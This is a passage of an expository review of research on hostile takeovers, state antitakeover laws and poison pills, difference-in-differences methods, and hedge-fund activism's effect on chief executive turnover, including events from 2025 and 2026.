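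In 1967, 40% of takeovers were hostile. The following year Congress passed the Williams Act, which regulates tender offers, and by 1969 the share had fallen to 8.3%. It peaked again at 28.9% in the 1970s and rose again in the 1980s. Since then it has averaged less than 5%, with an upturn in 2013. The early figures may be slightly too high, because Cain and colleagues dropped mergers that the newspaper had not covered, and quiet, friendly deals were probably the most likely to go unreported.

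The share of takeovers that are hostile also depends on how many friendly ones there are, so the risk to managers is easier to judge from the proportion of all listed companies that hostile buyers acquired each year. That proportion peaked at 0.52% in 1973, or about one company in 190, and reached a lower peak of 0.23% in 1987. From 1995 on, it never exceeded about 0.10%, or one in 1,000.

Even in 1973, hostile takeovers were only about a quarter as common as dismissals are at the largest companies, where boards remove about 2% of chief executives a year. These rates may understate the threat, because Cain and colleagues counted only completed takeovers, and a failed bid can also frighten a board into replacing the chief executive.

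The rate of hostile takeovers also changes for reasons unrelated to shareholders' power. Bidders cannot take over even a badly run company if they cannot raise the money, and Cain and colleagues found that hostile takeovers became less common when companies had to pay more to borrow relative to the central bank's benchmark rate.

### Hostile bids in 2025 and 2026

According to Paul, Weiss, hostile and unsolicited offers made up 17.9% of offers for American companies worth at least $100 million in 2023, 17.6% in 2024, 14.1% in 2025 and 14.2% in the 12 months to July 2026. These percentages are about three times those of Cain and colleagues for recent decades. But they include offers that failed and unsolicited offers that the board may have welcomed, so they are not evidence that hostile takeovers have returned to their 1970s level.

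Lawyers at a rival firm, Wachtell, describe a "modest increase" in hostile and unsolicited activity in 2025, without giving figures (Goldfeld, Roth and colleagues, 2025, *Mergers and Acquisitions*). For the number of hostile offers to rise while their share fell from 17.6% to 14.1%, the total number of offers would have had to grow by about a quarter. That seems unlikely, because Paul, Weiss found that the number of American deals of all sizes fell by 1.9%. But the total value of those deals rose by 61%, so Wachtell's lawyers may have meant the value of bids rather than their number.

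The largest of these bids was for Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO and CNN. Warner had said it was open to selling all or part of itself, and in December 2025 it agreed to sell its studio and streaming business to Netflix. Paramount, a rival studio under David Ellison, complained that Warner's managers had never seriously engaged with its own offers and made a tender offer directly to the shareholders. Warner's leaders repeatedly backed Netflix. Then Paramount raised its offer to $31 a share for the whole company, Netflix withdrew, and in late February Warner and Paramount signed a merger agreement (Grantham-Philips 2026, *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*).

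Shareholders approved the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery in April. Twelve state attorneys general fought it but settled in September (Manfredi, 2026, *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes*). The takeover closed on October 6, 2026, for $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with debt. Warner's chief executive, David Zaslav, left with $606.1 million from his shares and equity awards (The A.V. Club, 2026, *David Zaslav pockets $606 million as he bids buh-bye to Warner Bros*), despite "82% shareholder opposition and missed financial targets" (Lang, 2026, *David Zaslav Walks With $606 Million As WB Workers Face More Cuts*).

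Cain and colleagues' definition would count this as a hostile takeover, since the offer was unsolicited and Warner resisted it for more than two months, while a list based on the final agreement would count it as friendly. Neither label describes the dispute very well, because Warner's board had already decided to sell and was resisting a particular buyer. The same is true of another bid on Wachtell's list, Novo Nordisk's offer for the drug developer Metsera, which Pfizer eventually bought for $10 billion.

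The shareholders had some control, because a bidder could appeal directly to them and the board changed its decision, though the higher price and Netflix's withdrawal might have been enough on their own to change it. Zaslav's exit is much weaker evidence that owners can punish a manager. Kaplan and Minton would count it as an external departure, while Fee and colleagues would leave it out of their data.

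### What happened to the managers

Kenneth Martin and John McConnell found in *Corporate Performance, Corporate Takeovers, and Management Turnover* (1991) that top managers left much more often after a successful tender offer than before it. Targets whose top manager left had previously done worse than others in their industry, and worse than targets whose top manager stayed. This is what Manne's argument predicts. If managers left only because the buyer already had a chief executive, departures would be equally common at good and bad performers.

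A company may not do any better after a takeover. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the research on mergers, concludes that the market for corporate control "produces no meaningful benefits at all". This is compatible with Martin and McConnell's results, because a buyer can remove a poor manager and still overpay or run the company badly.

If the threat of takeover disciplines managers, it should also affect companies that are not taken over. *The Decline of Takeovers and Disciplinary Managerial Turnover* (Wayne Mikkelson and Megan Partch, 1997) compares companies that stayed independent in 1984–1988, when takeovers were common, with similar companies in 1989–1993, when they were not. Top managers left less often in the second period, and their departures were less closely tied to poor performance. Boards seem to have been stricter with managers when a takeover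 was more likely.

However, the comparison covers only one rise and fall in takeovers, and the economy and other things also changed around 1989. Huson and colleagues found no significant weakening of the link, but they counted different departures, so it is hard to say which study is right. Even if Mikkelson and Partch are right, the weakening did not last. Kaplan and Minton found a stronger link from 1998 on, even though hostile takeovers remained rare.

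### Why hostile takeovers became rarer

The decline has at least five possible explanations, which imply different degrees of owner control and predict different patterns of turnover.

| Explanation | Departures at companies that stay independent | Departures through takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Managers have better defenses | Fewer, with a weaker link to performance | Fewer |
| Boards act sooner | More, with a stronger link to performance | Fewer at badly run companies |
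| Managers own more shares and options | Possibly fewer, if managers perform better | As many or more, because managers gain from a sale |
| Activists do the job more cheaply | More at companies that activists target | Fewer, unless activists press for a sale |
| Bids turn friendly under threat | Little change | As many, especially at badly run companies |

Mikkelson and Partch's results fit the obvious explanation that better defenses made hostile takeovers rarer. But defenses don't seem to have simply kept buyers out, because Cain and colleagues found that mergers as a whole became more common over the period, after allowing for companies' size and age and the cost of borrowing. They suggest that bidders who would once have made a hostile offer may now need the board's agreement. They estimate that hostile takeovers became less common after some laws but more common after courts and legislatures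 approved the poison pill.

Kaplan and Minton did not find that departures through takeovers were concentrated at companies that were doing badly. Such departures should have been concentrated there if most buyers in friendly takeovers were replacing bad managers. The results therefore count against the idea that most friendly takeovers are really hostile, and favor the idea that boards act sooner.

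Pay in shares could explain why managers stopped fighting. A chief executive loses a salary and a position when the company is sold, but one with a large shareholding also collects the premium on those shares. Zaslav's $606.1 million is an extreme case. If this explanation is right, removals are a less reliable measure of owner control, because managers who are paid well enough leave without a struggle, whether or not the owners could have forced them out.

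Activism is unlikely to explain the original decline, because hostile takeovers had become rare by the early 1990s, well before hedge-fund campaigns were common. It may help explain why they stayed rare. But hostile takeovers picked up in 2013 as activism was rising, which one would not expect if activism were only a substitute for takeovers. *Hedge Fund Activism vs. Hostile Takeover Bids* (Burkart and Lee, 2015) offers a possible explanation. In its model, activists can also broker takeovers, so more activism can lead to more bids.

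## Natural experiments with antitakeover laws and poison pills

If better defenses made hostile takeovers rarer, managers who gained those defenses should have had less to fear from shareholders. Comparing companies with and without defenses is not enough to test this, because boards choose their own defenses. A board may adopt a poison pill because it expects bad results or a bid, and either could explain what its managers do next.

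State laws seemed to offer a way around this problem. In the 1980s and early 1990s, most states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, but in different years. Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever they did business. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) gives the example of two plants in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the Delaware company's managers gained protection, while a recession in New York would have hit both plants. Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside event changes conditions for some companies but not for similar ones.

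### What the laws do to a bidder

Researchers mostly use antitakeover laws that states passed after 1982, when the Supreme Court struck down an earlier generation of such laws. There are five main types, and Karpoff and Wittry count the states that have each.

| Type of law | States | Effect on a bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Business combination | 33 | A buyer that passes a set stake must wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its major assets |
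| Control share acquisition | 29 | A buyer that passes a set stake cannot vote its shares unless the other shareholders agree |
| Fair price | 27 | The buyer cannot pay late sellers much less than early ones |
| Poison pill | 35 | Boards have clear legal authority to adopt a pill |
| Directors' duties | 35 | Directors may refuse a bid for the sake of employees or the local community |

A business combination law can disrupt a bidder's plan for repaying its debt. Suppose a bidder borrows at 10% interest and plans to repay $500 million immediately by selling one of the company's divisions. If the law makes it wait three years, it pays about $150 million more in interest, although it also keeps the division's profits until then.

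Fair price laws target a different tactic, in which a bidder pays less for the shares it buys after gaining control. Suppose a company's shares trade at $10, and a bidder offers $13 for the first 51% of them and $8 for the rest once it has control. Shareholders rush to sell for fear of getting only $8, and the bidder pays an average of $10.55. If the law makes it pay everyone $13, shareholders no longer have a reason to rush, and the takeover costs almost a quarter more.

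Antitakeover laws usually do not restrict a bid that the board approves, so they mainly help directors resist bids they oppose.

### A four-cell comparison

Researchers estimate the effect of a law with a method called difference-in-differences. In this invented example, one group of companies comes under a new law and the other does not:

| Average hourly wage | Before the law | After the law | Change |
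|---|---|---|---|
| Covered companies | $10.00 | $10.40 | +$0.40 |
| Other companies | $9.80 | $10.10 | +$0.30 |

Wages rose by 30 cents at companies the law did not cover, so the estimated effect of the law is the remaining 10 cents, or 1% of the original wage. The covered companies' higher starting pay does not bias this estimate, but the estimate is right only if wages in both groups would have risen equally without the law. If the covered companies were already raising pay faster, the estimate wrongly includes that extra increase.

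With many states and years, researchers use a regression instead:

y_it = a_i + b_t + d × L_it + e_it

Here y_it is the outcome at company i in year t, a_i is that company's usual level, and b_t is whatever affected all companies that year. L_it is 1 if a law covers the company and 0 if not, d is the estimated effect of the law, and e_it is the variation left over.

### The quiet life

Bertrand and Mullainathan applied this method to business combination laws, using Census Bureau records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995. After a law passed, wages at the covered companies rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar workers. The companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, so their overall size did not change. Productivity and the return on capital fell.

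Managers with less to fear from takeovers seemed to avoid unpleasant decisions and pay workers more to keep the peace, rather than build empires as many economists had expected. Bertrand and Mullainathan compare this to the economist John Hicks's remark that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". The timing of the wage increases is also consistent with the laws having caused them. Production workers' wages were only 0.4% higher in the year before a law, too little to distinguish from zero, but 1.9% higher from the second year after it.

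Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that business combination laws reduced profits mainly in industries with little competition. They measured each industry's concentration by adding up the squares of its companies' market shares. After a law passed, yearly profits fell by 1.5% of assets in the most concentrated fifth of the sample and by only 0.1% in the least concentrated fifth. Wages and overhead costs rose only where competition was weak.

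If this is right, competitors can discipline managers whom shareholders cannot easily remove. Good performance in a competitive industry is then poor evidence of owner control, because the managers might have performed just as well without it.

### A pill that any board can adopt

Corporate lawyers found such results odd because they generally considered these laws irrelevant. Catan and Kahan (2014), in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes*, argue that business combination, control share and fair price laws added little because boards already had the poison pill, a stronger defense.

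A board can benefit from a poison pill without having one in force. If a bidder makes a tender offer for a company without a pill, the directors can adopt one the next day without asking shareholders. The bidder must keep its offer open for 20 business days, so by the time it can buy the shares, it faces the same dilution as it would at an otherwise identical company that already had a pill. Lawyers call this unused power to adopt a pill a "shadow pill".

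The earliest pills let shareholders buy the bidder's stock at a discount, but only if the bidder went on to merge with its target. James Goldsmith took control of the paper company Crown Zellerbach in 1985 despite such a pill, by buying a majority of the shares and forgoing the merger. Boards soon added the modern kind, which a large stake alone triggers. Catan and Kahan report that nobody had ever acquired a company with one of these in place. A bidder can still succeed if the board cancels the pill and agrees to a sale, as Twitter's did.

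Delaware's highest court approved poison pills in 1985, but in the next four years courts applying the law of six other states rejected the modern kind or cast doubt on it. Those states then passed laws to allow it. For a few years, therefore, some companies had an antitakeover law but no reliable pill. According to Catan and Kahan, the law did not stop the takeover in the few hostile bids for such companies. These cases are direct but limited evidence that the laws were weak. Catan and Kahan also re-ran three finance studies and found that the reported effects disappeared once they corrected the methods.

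A shadow pill protects managers only if the directors are willing to use it. In their review of takeover defenses, Karpoff and Wittry note that far fewer large companies now keep a pill in force. Boards may think they can always adopt one later, or directors may have learned that adopting a pill can damage their careers. If adopting a pill does damage directors' careers, a state law might still help managers because the directors would not need to adopt one. Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much*, doubts this, because directors who rely on a state law must also refuse the bid, and shareholders have no obvious reason to resent that less than the adoption of a pill.

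### What else differed between the companies

Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, accept that the laws can matter but show that the usual comparison is badly flawed. Massachusetts, for example, passed one of the earlier generation of laws in May 1976. It required bidders to keep their offers open for 60 days and let the target demand a hearing before a state official. This law protected managers more than the later ones did, and it lasted until the Supreme Court's ruling in 1982. A typical study would nevertheless treat Massachusetts companies as unprotected from 1976 until July 1989, when the state passed its business combination law. For almost half of that period, managers were safer than they were after 1989.

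The problem is widespread because 38 states had such laws before 1982, and these laws had covered 90% of the companies that later came under a business combination law.

Several other things make it hard to isolate the effect of one law:

- Only Delaware and Texas passed a business combination law without having another antitakeover law already or passing one at the same time.
- Nobody could be sure the laws would hold up in court. The Supreme Court upheld a control share law in 1987, and a federal appeals court upheld a business combination law in 1989.
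- About 11% of the companies in a large governance database opted out of at least one law.
- Some companies had asked for the laws. At least 46 of them promoted 49 laws in 23 states.

Boeing was one of these companies. On July 28, 1987, Mesa Petroleum announced plans to buy $15 million of its shares, and within two weeks Washington State had passed a business combination law. The law was hardly an outside event for Boeing, and anything unusual its managers did afterwards could have been a response to Mesa rather than to the law. It probably was an outside event for most other companies in the state.

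Karpoff and Wittry then re-tested seven outcomes that earlier researchers had linked to business combination laws. With only basic controls, all seven links were statistically significant. When they added controls for other laws, court rulings and companies that lobbied for the laws, the links with profits, capital spending, growth in plant and equipment, and cash holdings were no longer significant. The laws were still linked to more debt, higher overhead costs and slower growth in assets. Poison pill laws were linked to lower profits, more debt and higher overhead. Karpoff and Wittry concluded that not every earlier result was spurious, but that researchers should use these added controls and pay more attention to poison pill laws.

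### Newer estimators

Baker re-ran the same seven tests after correcting the records of where companies were incorporated. The database most researchers use lists only a company's latest state of incorporation. Catan and Kahan had criticized earlier studies for relying on these records, but correcting them made little difference.

The method itself was a bigger problem. A standard regression gives one average difference between the years before and after a law, so it can hide a change that began before the law passed. Baker estimated the difference separately for each year and found that many of the supposed effects either began before the laws passed or were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

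Another problem is that states passed their laws in different years. Suppose a law raises overhead costs by 1 percentage point in its first year and by another point each year after that. One state passes the law in 1986 and a second state in 1988. Between 1987 and 1988, the law's effect grows from 2 to 3 points in the first state and from 0 to 1 point in the second. If the regression uses the first state's companies as a comparison for the second's, costs rise by 1 point in both groups and the law seems to have no effect. If the effect had grown faster in the first state, the law would seem to have reduced costs.

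Baker avoided this by never using companies already under a law as the comparison group. Most estimates for business combination laws were then close to zero. Pill laws still seemed to raise debt and overhead, so he tested these two outcomes and profits again with another estimator, which also avoids controls that the law itself might have changed. None of these estimates was statistically significant. The closest was a rise in debt of about 2% of assets. Most theories predict a fall, because debt constrains managers and those safe from takeovers should want less of it.

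| Reported effect of business combination laws | With Karpoff and Wittry's controls | With Baker's methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lower profits | Not significant | No clear effect |
| More debt, higher overhead, slower growth in assets | Significant | No clear effect |
| Higher wages, fewer plant openings and closings | Not tested | Not tested |
| Larger fall in profits where competition is weak | Not tested | Not tested |

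The findings in the first two rows no longer have reliable support. No re-test has overturned the quiet-life findings on wages and plants, but they come from the same kind of staggered comparison and still need re-testing. Giroud and Mueller's result is in a similar position. An average effect near zero is compatible with a real fall in profits in a few industries with little competition.

Baker's results do not prove that the laws were harmless either. With basic controls, his estimate for pill laws is compatible with anything from a fall in profits of 3.0% of assets to a rise of 1.7%. Giroud and Mueller found an average fall of only 0.6% after business combination laws, and these tests could easily miss an effect of that size.

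Share prices give some independent evidence. In research that Karpoff and Wittry cite, shares fell by about 0.5% on news of a business combination law and 1.1% on news of a pill law. The laws had almost no effect on the shares of companies that already had defenses. Investors thus seem to have thought the laws gave some managers new protection, which is hard to explain if every board already had an equally good shadow pill. But several other studies found no significant fall in response to business combination laws.

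### Whether the laws reduced hostile bids

The laws were meant to discourage hostile bids, so their effect might be clearest there. Cain and colleagues tested whether 17 takeover laws, a term they use to include some court decisions, affected hostile takeovers between 1965 and 2014. In the version published in 2017, pill laws and business combination laws had no discernible effect, while fair price laws reduced hostile takeovers.

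In Cain and colleagues' 2014 draft, by contrast, business combination laws were associated with fewer hostile takeovers, and the approval of poison pills was associated with more. Such large changes between versions suggest that the estimates are fragile. Comparisons are also difficult because business combination laws spread so fast. The companies they covered made up none of the stock market's value before 1985 and over 95% of it by 1990, which left few large companies without coverage to serve as a comparison group.

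The result for fair price laws counts against the view that the poison pill made every other defense redundant. But testing 17 ineffective laws at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive on average, so the result needs support from other data.

Managers may feel safer under an antitakeover law even if a precise estimate shows that it had no effect on bids. Giroud and Mueller point out that a law can raise both the cost of a bid and the gain from it. Suppose a law adds $2 a share to the cost of a takeover, and managers who feel safer let the company's value fall another $2 a share below its potential. A bidder who can restore that value makes the same profit as before, so bids are just as frequent, but shareholders have lost $2 a share.

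### Firm value and control

Cain and colleagues also combined the laws into an index of protection and compared it with company value. In the published version, better-protected companies were worth less, which fits the idea that protection lets managers neglect shareholders' interests. In the 2014 draft, however, protected companies were worth more between 1965 and 1979, when many bidders used coercive offers, and worth less only from the 1980s. Protected companies also sold for higher premiums.

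Firm value is a poor measure of owner control. Suppose a board uses its pill to block a bid of $12 a share and then gets the bidder to pay $14. The shareholders are better off, even though the pill reduced their power to sell without the board's consent. If the shares had instead fallen to $9 after the board blocked the bid, the shareholders would have been poorer but had the same power to sell.

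The studies of wages, plants and profits have a similar limitation. They can show what managers do when owners lose power over them only if the laws took that power away, which Catan and Kahan dispute. If boards could already block a bid, we cannot infer from the absence of any effect how managers would behave if owners could easily replace them. The American experiments are better evidence against the common shortcut of measuring how entrenched a company's managers are by counting its formal defenses.

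### Takeover laws abroad

*Does Takeover Activity Cause Managerial Discipline?* (Lel and Miller, 2015) comes closer to measuring control, because it examines whether managers lost their jobs. It uses laws passed in other countries at different times, which generally made takeovers easier. After such a law, buyers took over poorly performing companies more often, and companies became more likely to replace chief executives who were doing badly. Directors of companies that became targets were also more likely to lose their board seats.

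CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Takeover Threats, Job Security Concerns, and Earnings Management* (2017) describes 13 laws from 1995 to 2004 that made takeovers easier. Taiwan gave buyers tax breaks and allowed them to pay off remaining shareholders in cash, the Philippines simplified government approval, and India abolished some takeover defenses. An American business combination law, by contrast, added another obstacle for bidders who might already face a poison pill.

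The increase in replacements of poorly performing chief executives was largest in countries with weak investor protection, which makes sense if shareholders there had few other ways to remove a bad manager. The result fits Mikkelson and Partch's finding that departures in the United States were less closely tied to poor performance when takeovers became rarer. But Lel and Miller's comparison is also staggered, and a country that reforms its takeover law may also change its courts, stock exchange rules or banks at the same time. Their results are good evidence, but not proof, that the threat of takeover makes boards stricter.

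The threat can also make managers harder to judge. The same CLS Blue Sky Blog article reports that, after the 13 laws, managers who feared for their jobs more often used accounting choices to improve their reported profits, and that their companies' accounts became less transparent. Shareholders in these countries had gained more power to remove bad managers, but could rely less on the accounts to identify them.

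## Studies of activist campaigns and their outcomes

An activist investor can press a company to change without buying enough shares to trigger a poison pill. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) examines 1,059 campaigns that 236 hedge funds ran at American companies between 2001 and 2006. The median stake was 6.3% of the shares at the start and 9.1% at its peak, below the level that triggers most pills. With so few votes of its own, an activist gets its way only if the board gives in or other shareholders support it.

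### The course of a campaign

A fund usually buys its shares quietly and then states its purpose in a Schedule 13D. In almost half of the campaigns, the fund said only that it would talk to management about raising the company's value. The other funds stated a goal and used more forceful tactics, often several in the same campaign.

| What the fund did | Share of campaigns |
|---|---|
| Only talked to management | 48.3% |
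| Sought board seats without a confrontation | 11.6% |
| Made a formal proposal or criticized the company in public | 32.0% |
| Threatened a proxy contest or a lawsuit | 7.6% |
| Started a proxy contest | 13.2% |
| Sued the company | 5.4% |
| Tried to take control, for example with a takeover bid | 4.2% |

The auction house Sotheby's faced several of these tactics. Brav, Jiang and Keusch recount that in August 2013 the hedge fund Third Point disclosed a large stake, complained that Sotheby's was missing out on a boom in luxury goods and called for the chief executive's removal. The board refused, so Third Point started a proxy contest, which the two sides settled before the shareholders voted. Three of the fund's candidates, including its founder, Daniel Loeb, joined the board, and the chief executive announced his resignation soon afterwards, according to *Activists’ CEOs* (Keusch, 2019).

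### What a campaign costs

*The costs of shareholder activism* (Gantchev, 2013) divides a campaign into three stages: negotiating over demands, seeking board seats and fighting a proxy contest. A campaign that goes through all three costs the activist an average of $10.71 million. Other estimates are much lower. *Leader-Follower Dynamics in Shareholder Activism*, a 2026 article in the Journal of Finance, cites one of $2.43 million. The data company Diligent puts activists' average spending on a proxy contest in 2024 at $1.6 million, which seems to leave out the earlier stages, and that of the companies they fought at $4.4 million.

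An activist cannot recover money already spent on negotiations, so at each stage it need only compare the remaining cost with the likely gain. Suppose a fund has spent $3 million on talks. Its shares would gain $6 million if the company gave in, and a proxy contest would cost another $5 million, with an even chance of success. The expected gain is $3 million, less than the cost of the contest, so the fund gives up. A board that can do the same calculation has little reason to make concessions.

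Boards have more to fear from a fund known for continuing its campaigns when a board resists. Keusch found that chief executives were more likely to leave when the activist had taken a larger share of its past campaigns to a proxy contest.

Few funds can afford to take a campaign as far as a proxy contest very often. Share prices rose by about 7% around the start of the campaigns that Brav and colleagues studied. With a gain of that size, a fund would need a stake of about $153 million to recover the $10.71 million cost of such a campaign, but three-quarters of the funds started with stakes of $40 million or less. A successful contest may bring a larger gain, but Gantchev estimates that costs use up more than two-thirds of activists' returns and leave the average activist with a net return close to zero. As with takeover bids, some badly run companies may escape a campaign because it would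 cost the activist more than it earned.

### Success rates and share prices

In the 548 campaigns with a stated goal, Brav and colleagues judged that the fund achieved its main aim in 40.6% and won major concessions in another 25.8%. It failed or withdrew in 21.4%, and most of the rest were unresolved. Companies resisted in 41.3% of cases, which means many of the boards that resisted must have eventually made concessions. These success rates depend on how much the funds asked for, since a fund that expects resistance may ask for less.

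Funds explicitly sought to remove a chief executive or chairman in 59 campaigns. They succeeded in 39.7% of them, and in another 29.3% the executive stayed but agreed to adopt policies like those the fund wanted. Shareholders exercised effective control in this second group too, but counts of departures leave these cases out.

The 7% rise in share prices did not reverse over the following year. Some of it could reflect the news that a clever investor thought the shares were cheap. To check this, Brav and colleagues looked at 312 cases in which an earlier filing had revealed the fund's holding. Prices still rose about 4% when the fund filed its Schedule 13D. They also fell about 4% when a fund sold its stake after an unsuccessful campaign. Investors seem to have expected activists to change companies, not only to pick good ones. But campaigns over governance, including those to remove chief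 executives, had no clear effect on share prices.

Chief executives of targeted companies left more often after a campaign. In the year before the campaign, their turnover rate was 2.5 percentage points above that of similar companies, a gap that could be due to chance. In the year after, it was 12.4 points above. This excludes chief executives who left because their company was sold or liquidated, so the true increase was probably larger.

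### Departures within two years

Keusch followed 1,584 activist campaigns that began between 1994 and 2016. In 655 of them, or 41%, the chief executive left within two years. Keusch compares this two-year figure with a normal annual rate of 10–15%, but the fair comparison is with the normal rate over two years. If 10–15% of chief executives leave each year, 19–28% have left after two years, which is still well below 41%.

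Activists tend to target companies that they think are doing badly. Suppose 30 of 100 companies are in trouble and 40% of those replace their chief executive within two years, compared with 15% of the other 70. The overall rate is 22.5%. If activists pick only troubled companies and have no influence, 40% of their targets will still change chief executives, and a researcher who compares this with the overall rate will wrongly attribute the difference to activism.

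Poor share returns alone probably don't explain Keusch's figure of 41%. In Jenter and Lewellen's data, 18.7% of chief executives left the worst-performing tenth of companies each year, which comes to about 34% over two years, so 41% would be high even if every target had been in that group. Brav and colleagues found that targets were typically profitable, with sound cash flows, so most were not in such bad shape. But activists may also look for things that share returns don't show, such as a chief executive the directors already want to replace.

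Keusch's main test uses companies that resisted an activist, for example by adopting a poison pill, suing or fighting a proxy contest. The rate of chief executive departures at these companies was 14.9 percentage points higher, after allowing for company size, performance and other differences. This suggests that the boards had not already planned the dismissals, because a board that was going to dismiss its chief executive anyway had no reason to fight an activist who wanted the same thing.

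This is good but not conclusive evidence of pressure. A board can resist a demand to break up the company while privately planning to replace its chief executive. Activists may also fight hardest where the case against the executive is strongest, and some of those executives would have left without a campaign.

At companies with more than one class of shares, founders or families often hold shares with extra votes, so an activist has little hope of winning an election. The departure rate of chief executives after campaigns was 23.7 percentage points lower at these companies than at those with a single class. If activists just picked chief executives who were about to leave, the distribution of votes should make little difference. However, companies with such shares may differ in other ways, and founders are not typical chief executives.

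### The choice of a successor

Some campaigns led to more than one change of chief executive, often because an interim served first, so Keusch examined 700 departures. Activists were involved in choosing the successor in 165 of them, or 24%. In about one campaign in ten, the chief executive left and the activist helped choose the replacement.

At Canadian Pacific Railway, the hedge fund manager William Ackman wanted the company to hire Hunter Harrison, who had made a rival railroad very efficient. The directors said Harrison was a poor match, but the board appointed him shortly after Ackman joined it. The activist's influence is less clear in most other cases. In 154 of the 165 cases, Keusch counted the activist as involved because it had gained a board seat before the appointment. The true share could be lower than 24%, because a new director may have had little influence on the decision,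 or higher, because activists may have influenced other appointments in private.

When activists were involved, companies hired an outsider 71% of the time, compared with 57% otherwise. Companies with activists involved also took longer over the search and more often used a recruitment firm. Their share prices rose by 2.1% on average when they announced the appointment. The average rise without an activist was 0.7%, too small to distinguish from zero.

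### The record numbers of 2025

The bank Barclays counted 255 activist campaigns worldwide in 2025 at companies worth more than $500 million, up from 243 in 2024 and just above the previous record of 249 in 2018. Its *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism*, by Rossman, Ferguson and colleagues, also reports that 32 American chief executives resigned within a year of a campaign, compared with 27 in 2024.

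Press reports are less clear about where these executives worked. The Star's *Activist investors set new campaigns record* (2026), an article about global campaigns, gives the figure of 32 without naming a country, and Fortune (2025) described the 27 as heads of "major global companies". The numbers in Barclays' *2024 Review of Shareholder Activism* (2025) support the view that these counts cover American campaigns. The review gives the percentage of each year's campaigns that were followed by a resignation. Multiplying those percentages by the number of American campaigns in 2020–2024 gives about 90 resignations, close to the 89 that Barclays counted. Using worldwide campaigns instead gives about 181.

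Alsheimer, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *2025 Shareholder Activism Trends and What to Expect in 2026*, put the increase at 60%, comparing 2025 with the average of the previous four years. Compared with 2024 alone, the increase is 19%.

| Year | American campaigns | Chief executives who resigned within a year of a campaign | Resignations per 100 campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 83 | 10 | 12 |
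| 2021 | 94 | 14 | 15 |
| 2022 | 144 | 14 | 10 |
| 2023 | 108 | 24 | 22 |
| 2024 | 115 | 27 | 23 |
| 2025 | 141 | 32 | 23 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because some resignations follow campaigns from the previous year. Still, it suggests that the record in 2025 came from more campaigns, and that each campaign was no more likely to end in a chief executive's resignation than in 2024. The big change was in 2023, around the time new voting rules began to let shareholders choose individual candidates from both sides' lists. The rules may have made directors more anxious to avoid a contest, but with so few resignations a year, chance could also explain part of the jump.

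Barclays counts a resignation whether or not the activist asked for it, so its total includes ordinary retirements. In 2023 and 2024, 20% of targets lost their chief executive within a year of a campaign, compared with average turnover of 12% in the S&P 500. If the targets would otherwise have had the same turnover as the S&P 500, about three in five of these departures would have happened anyway.

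Activists seldom demand a new chief executive in public, and only 5% of campaigns worldwide did so in 2024. But a board may respond to activist pressure without a public demand. CVS and Starbucks both changed chief executives that year without first giving an activist a board seat. The number of public demands is therefore a poor measure of the pressure on executives.

Campaigns became still more frequent in the first half of 2026. Barclays counted 136, up from 130 a year earlier, while Lazard's *Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026) reports 184, up 20% and the most for any half-year on record. In Lazard's data, the most common demands concerned mergers and sales, the use of the company's cash, board seats and strategy, rather than the removal of managers. Proxy contests at American companies doubled in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *The Recent Evolution of Shareholder Activism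 in the United States* (2025), but Barclays reports fewer in early 2026.

### Short-term gains and long-term owners

Critics say that activists make money for themselves at the expense of a company's future. Suppose a fund buys shares at $10 and makes the company cut its research budget. Profits rise, the shares reach $12 and the fund sells, making 20%. Three years later the company has no new products and its shares are worth $8, leaving the shareholders who stayed 20% worse off than before the campaign. Coffee and Palia (2016), whom Keusch cites, argue that campaigns destabilize companies by making them borrow more and pay more cash to shareholders.

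Activists sell fairly soon. Brav and colleagues estimate that the median fund held its stake for about 18 months. Target companies also borrowed more and paid out more to shareholders after a campaign, but the changes were modest. Debt rose by about 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 33.5% of debt plus shareholders' equity. Operating profits hardly changed in the first year and improved in the second, which would be surprising if activists were taking quick profits at the company's expense.

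Two years is too short to rule out long-term harm. Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015), in *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, therefore followed companies for five years after a campaign. They found no support for the claim that activists harm companies in the long run, even in the kinds of campaign that critics object to most. This seriously weakens the critics' general claim, but the results are averages, so activists may have damaged some companies and improved others.

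Keusch looked for the same kind of harm after activists helped choose a chief executive. These companies did not take on more debt than other targets that changed chief executives, and buyers were, if anything, less likely to acquire them. Over three years, their shares did about 15% better. In the published version, *Shareholder Activists and Frictions in the CEO Labor Market*, Keusch again found little evidence that the new executives were short-sighted. However, activists may have won board seats mainly at companies with good prospects, which would make their choice of executive look better than it was.

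Other shareholders can also refuse to support an activist whose plan they dislike. According to Alsheimer and colleagues, activists lost or only partly won many of the most prominent proxy contests in 2025 because large institutional investors would not back them. But more than 90% of the board seats that activists gained in the United States that year came from settlements, which a board can sign without asking the other shareholders.

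## Settlement contracts and surveys of private influence

An activist that settles with a board in exchange for seats almost always accepts a standstill, a promise not to buy more shares or press for further changes during a set period. Securities law requires American companies to disclose these contracts, so researchers can read the terms but have no access to the conversations that led to them.

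Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues (2019), in *Dancing With Activists*, collected settlement contracts by hand from filings and news archives. They followed 3,012 hedge-fund campaigns that began between 2000 and 2013, of which 399 led to a settlement and 137 to a contested vote. The share that led to a settlement rose from 3% of campaigns that began in 2000 to 21% of those that began in 2013, while the share that reached a vote rose only from 3% to 6%. In more than half of the settlements, the activist had not filed the documents that formally start a proxy contest.

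### When a board settles

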